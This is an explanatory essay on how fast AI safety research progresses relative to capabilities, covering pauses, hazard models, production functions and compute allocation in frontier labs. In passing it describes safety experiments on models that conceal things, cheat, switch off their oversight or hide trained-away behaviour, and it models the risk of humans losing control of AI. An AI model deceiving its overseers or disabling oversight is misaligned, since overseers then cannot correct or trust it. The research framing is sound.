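# Safety and capabilities effort in AI: relative rates of progress and the division of compute

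## Safety effort, capabilities effort and the ways to measure progress

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, and safety research aims to make them less likely to cause catastrophe. Progress in both comes mostly from work by people and computers, often inside the same companies and on the same chips. Skilled people and hardware are limited, so whoever divides them between the two also sets, deliberately or not, how fast safety progresses relative to capabilities.

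Much of this work happens in frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models among the most capable in existence. A lab's central resource is compute, the processing that AI chips do, usually measured in chip-hours. Labs use some of it to train new models and some to run experiments, which are smaller runs that test a method before the lab uses it in a full training run. A large part goes to inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Labs also use compute for monitoring, in which a program checks what models are doing and flags problems.

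Capabilities research includes finding training methods that reach the same skill with fewer chip-hours, and training a model by trial and error to finish long programming jobs alone. Safety researchers trace a model's internal activity to find out whether it is concealing something, or give a model the chance to cheat or switch off its oversight and then look for training that prevents that behaviour. Many projects do some of both. "Effort" on either side covers researchers, compute and, increasingly, AI labour, meaning research tasks that AI models carry out.

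*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, and assumes a starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. The safety compute share depends on which total is used, since safety research gets 5 percent of all the lab's compute but about 9 percent of its research compute. The paper has no separate category for monitoring, which a lab could count as either safety or serving customers.

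### Where the idea of steering relative speeds comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could attack.

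In that first version, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, despite its own dangers, because it could help against other dangers. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead applied the principle to AI itself and argued that a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control it. The book also describes a limiting case, in which an intervention that sped up everything by the same factor would change only when events happen.

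Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work against a distant danger is worth most. His answer implies that researcher-years of safety effort are not interchangeable, though he did not compare the speed of safety with that of capabilities. Early researchers may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway, and Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Work that changes a field's direction, builds skills or recruits more people is worth more when done early, perhaps by a factor of ten.

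He had 25 to 35 years in mind. By his own reasoning, the case for postponing specific research is weaker with less time left. Ord later added another reason for early research, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it by then, so each hour of work counts for more.

Ord also considered that some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding people to such work brings diminishing returns, so allowing more years can help when hiring more staff would not. He was least certain of this factor, and the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

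### Progress from effort and progress from waiting

An effort-based rate of progress depends on how much work people and machines do, and is zero if they do none. A calendar-time rate depends only on the passing of time. Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order, belongs with effort because each step requires work.

The effect of a pause on safety depends on who stops working and on whether safety knowledge grows only through effort or partly with time. Suppose that safety knowledge stands at 12 units and capabilities at 100, and that in a normal year safety gains 6 units and capabilities gain 20. Without a pause, safety reaches 18 when capabilities reach 120. If everyone stops for a year and all safety learning comes from effort, they reach those same levels a year later. If safety researchers keep working while capabilities stand still for that year, safety reaches 24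 by the time capabilities reach 120. If everyone stops but 2 of the 6 yearly units come from time alone, safety reaches 20.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, a theoretical paper on regulation, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) mention side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed. They call this learning by waiting and contrast it with learning by doing, in which scaling up a technology reveals its effects. Learning by doing differs from safety effort because it comes with a higher level of the technology, and in their model that level cannot be lowered if the effects turn out to be harmful.

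Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a second benefit of going slowly, which is time to develop remedies such as AI safety research. In their model, the chance that a dangerous technology becomes safe depends on the date and the scale of the technology, but not on how many people are working on the remedy. This simplification is reasonable while staffing stays constant, but it would give the wrong answer for a pause in which those people stopped working.

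In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capabilities progress so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He thinks the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend. He does not measure how much an extra year would reduce the risk.

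His argument makes the productivity of safety effort depend on how capable the available models are, and others assume the same. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that safety improves at a moderate pace until the first system with roughly human-level general ability exists. It then improves very fast for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the system itself, and still quickly for about a year before slowing again. These phases are modelling assumptions too. If they are roughly right, the safety progress gained from a year of work, and therefore from a pause, depends on how capable models are at the time.

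### Hazard, state risk and step risk

A pause also carries risk, because a catastrophe may happen while it lasts. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The death rate is an everyday example. On the figures Bostrom uses, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying within the year. Hazard adds up over a period to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event happens within that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11.3 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened.

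State risk builds up with the time spent in a given condition, while step risk comes from changing from one condition to another, however long the change takes. Bostrom illustrates both with a patient who has advanced heart disease. The patient runs a small risk of dying each day the disease goes untreated, which is a state risk. Bypass surgery would end that risk but brings a much larger risk on the operating table, which is a step risk. Waiting for a better surgeon lowers the step risk but adds to the state risk.

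Opinions differ on where AI belongs. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry that traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. Gan assumes half of each. In his model a system in use has repeated opportunities to do harm, so risk accrues every month, while training a stronger system is dangerous in itself. In symbols,

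hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk per month at the current capability level, k the step risk per unit of capability gained, v the pace of capabilities progress and S the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months at each level and therefore more state risk, while the step risk for the whole journey stays the same. Safety knowledge scales down both.

Gan's scenario covers 18 months of very fast progress with a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI (H = 1.39). A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute, lowers that chance to 40 percent. The 40 percent is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which gave it as a judgment about a somewhat different policy. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier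 AI* (2026) uses the same imposed pause and splits the resulting hazard into exposure during the pause and later hazard, which the extra safety knowledge reduces. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety work cuts later hazard to 36 percent of its former level, or 0.49, and exposure during the pause adds about 0.02. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of losing control.

If safety work stops during the pause as well, the same arithmetic puts the probability of catastrophe at about 76 percent, slightly worse than with no pause. Without any safety learning, the later hazard stays at 1.39, and the world faces twelve extra months of state risk. If the pause took away only the safety researchers' compute, the probability would be about 57 percent. This follows from Gan's assumption that half of normal safety learning, such as what a lab learns from studying models it has already deployed,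 needs no dedicated compute. None of these figures is a forecast, but the difference between 40 and 76 percent depends entirely on whether safety work continues.

### Four quantities that people confuse

People who say safety is "keeping up" or "falling behind" may be making any of four comparisons. The table applies each one to the imaginary case above, with the number of researchers added.

| | Safety | Capabilities | Comparison |
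|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 | Ratio of inputs: 0.10 |
| Progress in a year | 6 units | 20 units | Ratio of rates: 0.30 |
| Stock at the start of the year | 12 units | 100 units | Ratio of stocks: 0.12 |
| Growth of the stock in the year | 50% | 20% | Difference in growth rates: 30 percentage points |

The ratio of inputs compares the resources devoted to safety and to capabilities, and its value depends on whether they are measured in people, money or compute. The ratio of rates compares a year's progress in each. Because the years cancel, it also equals the safety gained per unit of capability gained, which is 0.30 in the example. The ratio of stocks compares all the progress accumulated so far. It rises whenever the ratio of rates is above it, that is, whenever safety has the higher growth rate. In the example it rises from 12/100 to 18/120, or from 0.12 to 0.15.

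A high growth rate can be misleading because it is easy to grow fast from a small base. In the table, safety grows two and a half times as fast as capabilities in percentage terms, yet the gap widens from 88 units to 102 over the year. Anyone who claims that safety is growing faster also needs to say what is growing, since headcount can double without knowledge doubling.

Safety and capability have no common unit of measurement, so a ratio of their rates of progress, such as 0.30, is informative only when someone compares two plans, or two dates, in the same units. Gan measures capability on a scale from zero at the start of his scenario to one at the end. He measures safety knowledge by how far it reduces hazard, so that each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge halves the hazard from then on. In these units, the ratio measures how much the hazard shrinks for each step in capability.

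His model also shows how much the ratio of rates can differ from the ratio of inputs. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent by taking compute from customers doubles the ratio of inputs, but raises safety learning, and so the ratio of rates, by only about a fifth. If the lab keeps its split at 5 to 50 for the scenario's 18 months, capabilities progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, because compute grows and stronger models do research faster. Safety learning continues at its original monthly pace, so the ratio of rates falls by a factor of about 28 while the ratio of inputs stays the same. The fall is this large because he assumes that more compute and better models speed up only capabilities research. If they sped up both sides equally, the ratio of rates would not change.

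## Why the ratio of the two rates matters

A falling ratio of rates is a problem only if the ratio, rather than the speed of either side, determines how safe AI is when it becomes powerful. The simplest case where this is true is a race to a threshold. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous once capability reaches 1,000 units, and that people can control it only if safety has reached 100 units by then. Both start at zero. Capability gains 100 units a year and safety gains 5, so capability reaches the threshold after ten years, when safety is at 50.

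If both rates double, capability gets there in five years while safety gains 10 units a year, and safety again stands at 50. Doubling only the safety rate gives 10 units a year for ten years, or 100. Halving only the capabilities rate gives 5 units a year for twenty years, which is also 100. Writing r_S for the safety rate and r_C for the capabilities rate,

safety at the threshold = 1,000 × r_S / r_C

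Because the years cancel, people have enough safety whenever the ratio of the safety rate to the capabilities rate is at least 0.1, however soon the threshold comes. In the example, the ratio starts at 0.05. People can raise it to 0.1 by speeding up safety, slowing capabilities, or both. For instance, they could speed up safety by 40 percent and slow capabilities by 30 percent.

### Adding up hazard along the way

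A catastrophe could also happen before capability reaches any such threshold, and 50 units of safety may be worth a good deal more than none. Gan's hazard formula, with its state risk h, step risk k and safety knowledge S, allows for both. At speed r_C, a small advance dC takes dC/r_C years. Multiplying the yearly hazard, (h + k × r_C) × e^(−S), by that time gives the hazard of the one advance, and adding up all the advances gives the total:

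H = ∫ [h(C)/r_C + k(C)] × e^(−S(C)) dC

Here S(C) is the level of safety when capability reaches C, and it grows by r_S/r_C with each unit of capability. The probability of catastrophe is again 1 − e^(−H). The capabilities rate also appears by itself, as the denominator of the state-risk term. Without state risk that term is zero, and the two rates affect the probability of catastrophe only through their ratio.

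For a worked example, let capability run from 0 to 1, let k be 1, and let both rates be 0.1 a year, so that the whole advance takes ten years. When h, k and the rates are constant, the integral becomes

H = (h/r_C + k) × (1 − e^(−q))/q, with q = r_S/r_C

With no state risk and q = 1, H is 0.63 and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. Doubling both rates leaves q at 1, so H and the probability stay the same. Doubling the safety rate or halving the capabilities rate raises q to 2, which lowers H to 0.43 and the probability to 35 percent.

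The average ratio does not fully determine the probability of catastrophe here, because safety knowledge reduces only the hazard that comes after it. If the ratio is 2 for the first half of the advance and 0 for the second half, the probability is 39 percent. If the halves are reversed, it is 56 percent, although safety ends at the same level as in the baseline in both cases.

State risk changes the picture more. The table adds a state risk of 0.1 a year.

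| | Years taken | Ratio of rates | No state risk | State risk of 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 | 47% | 72% |
| Both rates doubled | 5 | 1 | 47% | 61% |
| Safety doubled | 10 | 2 | 35% | 58% |
| Capabilities halved | 20 | 2 | 35% | 73% |

With state risk included, doubling both rates helps because the world spends five years at dangerous levels of capability instead of ten. Halving the capabilities rate was as good as doubling the safety rate when there was no state risk, but it is now slightly worse than changing neither. The better ratio still lowers the hazard of each year, but the dangerous period lasts twice as long. Doubling the safety rate lowers the total risk whatever the state risk is, while halving the capabilities rate lowers it, with these numbers, only if the state risk is below about 0.086 a year.

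A slowdown can also help at one stage and harm at another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, gives a formula for the value of a short pause during which safety work continues. The formula weighs the reduction in later hazard, which is larger when more danger lies ahead, against the hazard of waiting. In the worked example with state risk, a one-year pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 71.8 to 71.0 percent. The same pause halfway through raises it to 72.1 percent, because less danger is left for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing switches from helpful to harmful when capability reaches about 0.31. These results assume that state risk is the same at every capability level. If it rises with capability, as Gan assumes, early pauses look better still.

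### Dangers that have nothing to do with AI

The state risk in the integral comes from AI itself, so AI safety research reduces it. But that research does not make nuclear war or engineered pandemics less likely, and their hazard adds up for as long as the world waits. If this background hazard is b per year, it adds b/r_C to the total, and the factor e^(−S) does not apply to it.

In the worked example, if a background hazard of 10 percent a year replaces AI's state risk, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent in the baseline, 68 percent with both rates doubled, 76 percent with safety doubled and 91 percent with capabilities halved. But 10 percent a year is an enormous hazard for anything that could end civilisation. At 0.1 percent a year, halving capabilities lowers the probability from 47 to 36 percent, nearly as much as with no background hazard. Halving capabilities lowers the probability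 as long as the background hazard is below about 2 percent a year.

Other dangers count against delaying advanced AI only if advanced AI would end them. If it left the danger of nuclear war unchanged, for example, its arrival date would not affect that danger. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) assumed that a superintelligent system with the right goals could remove nearly all other threats, an assumption that favours speed. He guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those guesses, a year's delay is worthwhile if it adds less than one percentage point of other risk.

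The risk from natural disasters is far smaller than that. McAleese uses Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural existential risks together, or 0.0001 percent a year. He worried more about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which humanity might have to face without AI's help if AI came later. His estimate of one percentage point a year is very uncertain, as he says, and he made it when the field was much smaller and the models much weaker.

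### When speeding up both efforts changes the ratio

Much of the argument so far assumes that people can double both rates together, but doubling all the work may not achieve this. In the threshold race, suppose that 2 of the 5 units of safety gained each year come from time alone and 3 from effort. Doubling all effort brings the threshold forward to year five. Safety then gains 6 units a year from effort but still 2 from time, so it reaches 40 instead of 50. Halving all effort gives 3.5 units a year for twenty years, or 70. Doubling safety effort is also no longer equivalent to halving capabilities effort, since the first gives 80 units and the second 100.

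Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, reached a similar result without assuming any learning from time alone. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), he asked whether people worried about AI should welcome economic growth. He expected safety research to be more mathematical and to depend more on insights that build on each other, while builders of unsafe AI could combine many pieces made in parallel and would gain more from raw computing power. A richer world would then speed up capabilities more than safety, even if both got the same increase in resources. If twice the resources doubled the capabilities rate but raised the safety rate by only half, safety in the threshold race would end at 37.5. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world where the default date for unsafe AI was 2055 to one where it was 2035.

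Commenters under the post disputed the premise. One argued that a slower economy only delays the result unless it changes the proportions of the work. Another thought that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial. A third suspected that chip progress was closer to its serial limit than safety research, since the chip industry already had all the money it could use. Yudkowsky had in mind a theory of how an AI could rewrite itself and keep its goals. His argument applies less well to much of today's safety research, which consists of experiments on existing models, many of which can run in parallel. How much extra people and chips raise each rate is an empirical question, and diminishing returns may differ between safety and capabilities.

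Safety work may also become more productive as models get stronger. Suppose that in the threshold race a year of safety work yields 2.5 units while capability is below 500 and 7.5 units above it. The baseline still gives 50 units, and so does doubling both efforts, because the work done at each capability level stays the same. Under this assumption, however, a slowdown yields more safety if it comes later. Halving the speed of capabilities during the first half of the race gives 62.5 units, while halving it during the second half gives 87.5, although both plans take fifteen years and use the same amount of work.

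That effect opposes the one found earlier, that knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a case with both effects, in which a month of safety work yields three times as much by the end of the scenario as at the start. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then a little after month nine, unless a strict limit on monthly hazard rules it out, and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. The size of that reduction depends on the same judgment-based inputs as the rest of Gan's scenario. The date is more interesting because it is well after the start, even though every month of waiting in that scenario is more dangerous than a month at the beginning.

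### When nobody knows how much safety is enough

The threshold race also set the required amount of safety at exactly 100 units, but nobody knows the real amount. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, having 50 units gives a 25 percent chance of success and having 100 gives 50 percent, so doubling the ratio doubles the chance. If even the order of magnitude is unknown, and the amount is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, then 50 units give a 42 percent chance and 100 units give 50 percent. The ratio determines the chance of success in both cases, but doubling it adds 25 percentage points in the first and fewer than 8 in the second. Someone who thinks the problem is either fairly easy or close to impossible can therefore accept the whole derivation and still expect a better ratio to help little.

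Safety may also come all at once, if control of advanced AI depends on a single discovery. Suppose the hazard rate for that discovery is a constant 0.07 a year. If advanced AI is ten years away, researchers have a 50 percent chance of making the discovery in time. Doubling either the safety work or the time available raises the chance to 75 percent. Doubling the rates of both safety and capabilities work leaves it at 50 percent, because the time available is halved. The odds therefore depend on the ratio here too, provided that doubling the safety work doubles the hazard rate. But anyone measuring the ratio would find no safety progress before the discovery and no need for more afterwards. From then on, slowing capabilities only prolongs exposure to any remaining state risk.

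### The case for going faster

If remaining at the same level of technology is dangerous, developing it faster can be safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed this idea into an economic theory and concluded that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself.

In their basic model, the hazard is always above zero and depends only on the overall level of technology. Total risk is the hazard at each level divided by the speed at which the world passes through that level, summed over all levels, which is the state-risk part of the integral above. A speed-up in the model advances all technologies together, including vaccines and the tools for engineering pathogens. It therefore corresponds to doubling both rates, which lowered the probability from 72 to 61 percent in the worked example.

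If technology stops for good, the hazard stays above zero forever, and because the sum runs over the whole future, a catastrophe is eventually certain. The paper's example is a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if that happened often enough, one of them would end in catastrophe.

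Speed helps in this model only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough for its total over time to be finite. Nothing in the basic model implies that it will, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner added a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. New technology raises the hazard unless the planner responds. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner spends a growing share on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for pollution in growing economies.

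Their result needs several assumptions:

- The value of extra consumption must fall by more than half whenever consumption doubles. Otherwise even the best policy leaves an eventual catastrophe certain.
- Society must be able to lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.
- The planner must choose well, though the planner may care rather little about the distant future.

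In a simulation with 2 percent growth and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The parameters are illustrative, but this is a small gain for so much progress, and it is small compared with the effect of changing the ratio in the examples above.

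Step risk weakens the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that pace makes no difference if each advance carries a fixed risk, as in models by the economist Charles Jones, although stopping permanently would avoid the later advances. Going faster can do harm if several advances at once are more dangerous than the same advances in sequence. Suppose that in the worked example the step risk per unit of capability doubles whenever the speed of capabilities doubles. With no state risk, doubling both rates raises the probability of catastrophe from 47 to 72 percent. With a state risk of 0.1 a year, the original speed is the safest, and either doubling or halving both rates raises the probability from 72 to 79 percent.

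In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They add, in a passage that the business publication 2PM reprints in *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this as an argument against technological pauses in general. The model does not support that argument, because it concerns the speed of technology as a whole.

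### Slowing capabilities and not safety

People who want to slow AI capabilities can accept nearly everything in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because they do not propose to slow everything. Amodei wants capabilities to advance more slowly while safety work continues, which changes the ratio of the two rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result holds only for a perfectly balanced acceleration. Gan likewise notes that their model covers the speed of a single, one-dimensional technology and not its direction.

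They even give a counterexample. Let the hazard at time t be A × x, where A is a technology that people can speed up and x = 1/(1 + t)² is a safety factor that improves over time regardless of what people do. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total hazard over all future time is 2, and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If people speed A up to grow as (1 + t)^1.5, safety cannot improve fast enough to compensate, so total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

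Their warning about stagnation also assumes that safety work stops along with everything else. In the worked example with a state risk of 0.1 a year, if capabilities progress stops for good at the halfway point and safety work stops too, catastrophe is certain in the long run, as they say. If safety work continues at its old rate, the state risk keeps shrinking, and the risk summed over all future time comes to 1.39, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. That is worse than the 72 percent from continuing at full speed, but the comparison favours continuing because it counts no danger after capability reaches 1.

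The size of the risk from waiting also matters. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. The background hazard of 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation fits that view, since it is a twentieth of the level at which halving capabilities stops being worthwhile in the worked example. The case for a slowdown is weaker once capable systems are in use, because they may carry a much larger state risk of their own, and a slowdown prolongs exposure to that risk.

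A separate objection concerns the planner. Countries may spend on dangerous technology because they fear falling behind a rival. A commenter on an earlier version of the theory, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that this fear can persist however rich they become. Growth would then not reliably reduce the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Another critique of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Growth deep dive 2*, written with input from Trammell, concluded that the paper should not change readers' views much.

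Speed need not come first, even if growth makes societies more willing to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same kind of economic model and notes that richer societies should increasingly put safety ahead of growth. It adds that, if transformative AI could come soon, even several years of favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones could be quite valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's advice is compatible with this, since they support well-targeted measures against risk that do little to slow general progress. Faster safety work fits that description most easily. In the worked example, it lowers the probability of catastrophe at every level of state risk, while slower capabilities progress does so only when that risk is low enough.

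## How researchers and compute turn into progress

Faster safety work takes more researchers, more compute or both, but doubling these resources rarely doubles progress. A lab that doubles its ratio of safety to capabilities resources may therefore raise its ratio of safety to capabilities progress by much less. Economists work out how much less with a production function, a formula that gives the expected output for any combination of inputs.

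For AI research the main inputs are labour and research compute, meaning the chips that run experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simple version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model):

rate of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same training compute. The two inputs, labour and research compute, both start at 1, so the formula gives the new rate of progress as a multiple of the old one. The exponents are elasticities, so one percent more labour raises the rate by about 0.55 percent, and one percent more research compute raises it by about 0.45 percent. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 1.37. Doubling both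 doubles the rate, because the exponents add up to one.

The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are guesses. He also finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. With four times the labour and the same compute, his central values give 2.15 times the software progress, while a labour exponent of 0.7 gives 2.6 times and one of 0.3 gives 1.5 times. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

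"Labour" in this formula means the speed at which people work, so with four times the labour, everyone at the company thinks, writes code and holds meetings four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people helps much less, partly because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, represents this duplication with its own exponent. When that exponent is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

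Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers do not make training runs larger. On this split, four times the labour speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.75, and doubling the pace would take about 5.3 times the labour.

### What it takes to double the ratio

Suppose the rate of progress in both safety and capabilities is proportional to the square root of total effort, counting people and compute together (an elasticity of one half). Doubling safety effort then increases the rate of safety progress by about 41 percent.

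| Change in effort | Safety rate | Capabilities rate | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety doubled | × 1.41 | × 1 | × 1.41 |
| Safety quadrupled | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Safety doubled, capabilities halved | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 2 |
| Both doubled | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 1 |

Doubling the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress requires quadrupling the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort. This could be done with four times the safety effort and capabilities effort unchanged, or with twice the safety effort and half the capabilities effort.

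The smaller safety effort is to begin with, the less capabilities effort has to be cut to quadruple the ratio between them. If there were 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, moving 214 people from capabilities to safety would quadruple the ratio, provided they were equally good at both jobs and their share of the compute moved with them. Safety effort would be 3.14 times as large and capabilities effort would fall by 21 percent, so the rate of capabilities progress would fall by only 11 percent.

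The elasticities may also differ. If safety's were 0.3 and capabilities' still 0.5, doubling safety effort would raise safety's rate of progress by 23 percent, and doubling the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress through safety effort alone would require ten times as much effort. Doubling both efforts would lower the ratio by 13 percent. Yudkowsky's worry about economic growth is similar, since growth that increases everyone's resources favors the side with the higher elasticity.

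### Whether safety research needs as much compute

Greenblatt's exponents apply to algorithms for making models more capable, and safety research could have quite different ones. Safety projects also vary a lot in how much compute they need. A mathematician studying what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction needs hardly any, while someone testing whether a new training method removes deception has to train models, perhaps many times, and then run them through thousands of test scenarios.

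Some safety research requires access to the newest models as well as compute. Researchers can develop methods for tracing a model's internal activity on small models that anyone can download. But to find out whether a new model deceives its overseers, they need that model, and often copies from before and after its safety training, which usually only the lab has. Researchers outside a frontier lab therefore can't do some of the work that those inside can, however much compute they have.

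Results from small experiments can also fail to hold for larger models. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how AI is speeding up the company's research, describes an experiment in which AI agents made great progress on a safety problem with about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production. If that is common, confirming a safety method may take nearly as much compute as capabilities research does, even when finding the method took little.

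Some steps in safety research have to happen in sequence, whatever the budget. Researchers must find a bad behaviour before they can train it away, and must finish the training before they can test whether the behaviour has gone or the model has learned to hide it. They have to check again with each new model. A project might need six weeks of thinking and programming followed by four weeks of training and testing. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and left the second unchanged, the project would take 4.6 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Capabilities projects have the same structure, and it is hard to say whether they or safety projects have the longer sequences of steps.

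### How far labour can replace compute

When AI makes labour plentiful, a team short of chips would like to use the labour in their place. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well that works. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without the other, and butter and margarine, where either will do. The general formula is

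rate = [0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Greenblatt's version is the case where σ equals 1. The table shows the rate of progress when labour grows and research compute does not.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 4 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10.2 |

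At 0.5 there is a ceiling of 2.2, however much labour the lab adds. With σ at 1 or above there is none.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for frontier experiments getting larger, so that the same chips run fewer of them, and its estimate of the elasticity is close to zero. The data on labs' research compute and wages were thin. Which estimate is right depends on whether a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, and the data do not settle that. Whitfill and Wu want randomised trials to estimate the elasticity better, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar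 case because experts disagree wildly.

Later theoretical work has mostly proposed more possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, experiment compute, training compute and compute for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest, but it leaves out experiments and training.

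Kwa uses Anthropic's code output to estimate how far more programming can make up for other kinds of research work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If other work were a strict bottleneck and programming had taken half of everyone's time, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution between programming and other research work is probably at least 0.5. This is little evidence about whether programming can make up for a shortage of chips, since researchers who write code faster may still have to wait to run it.

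If safety teams have less compute per researcher than capabilities teams, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute affects the two differently. If the elasticity is low, AI labour would do little for a safety team that is already waiting for chips, and the team would need a larger share of compute to benefit. Cheap AI labour could partly make up for a small share of compute if the elasticity is high.

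### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI labour in a frontier lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

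METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

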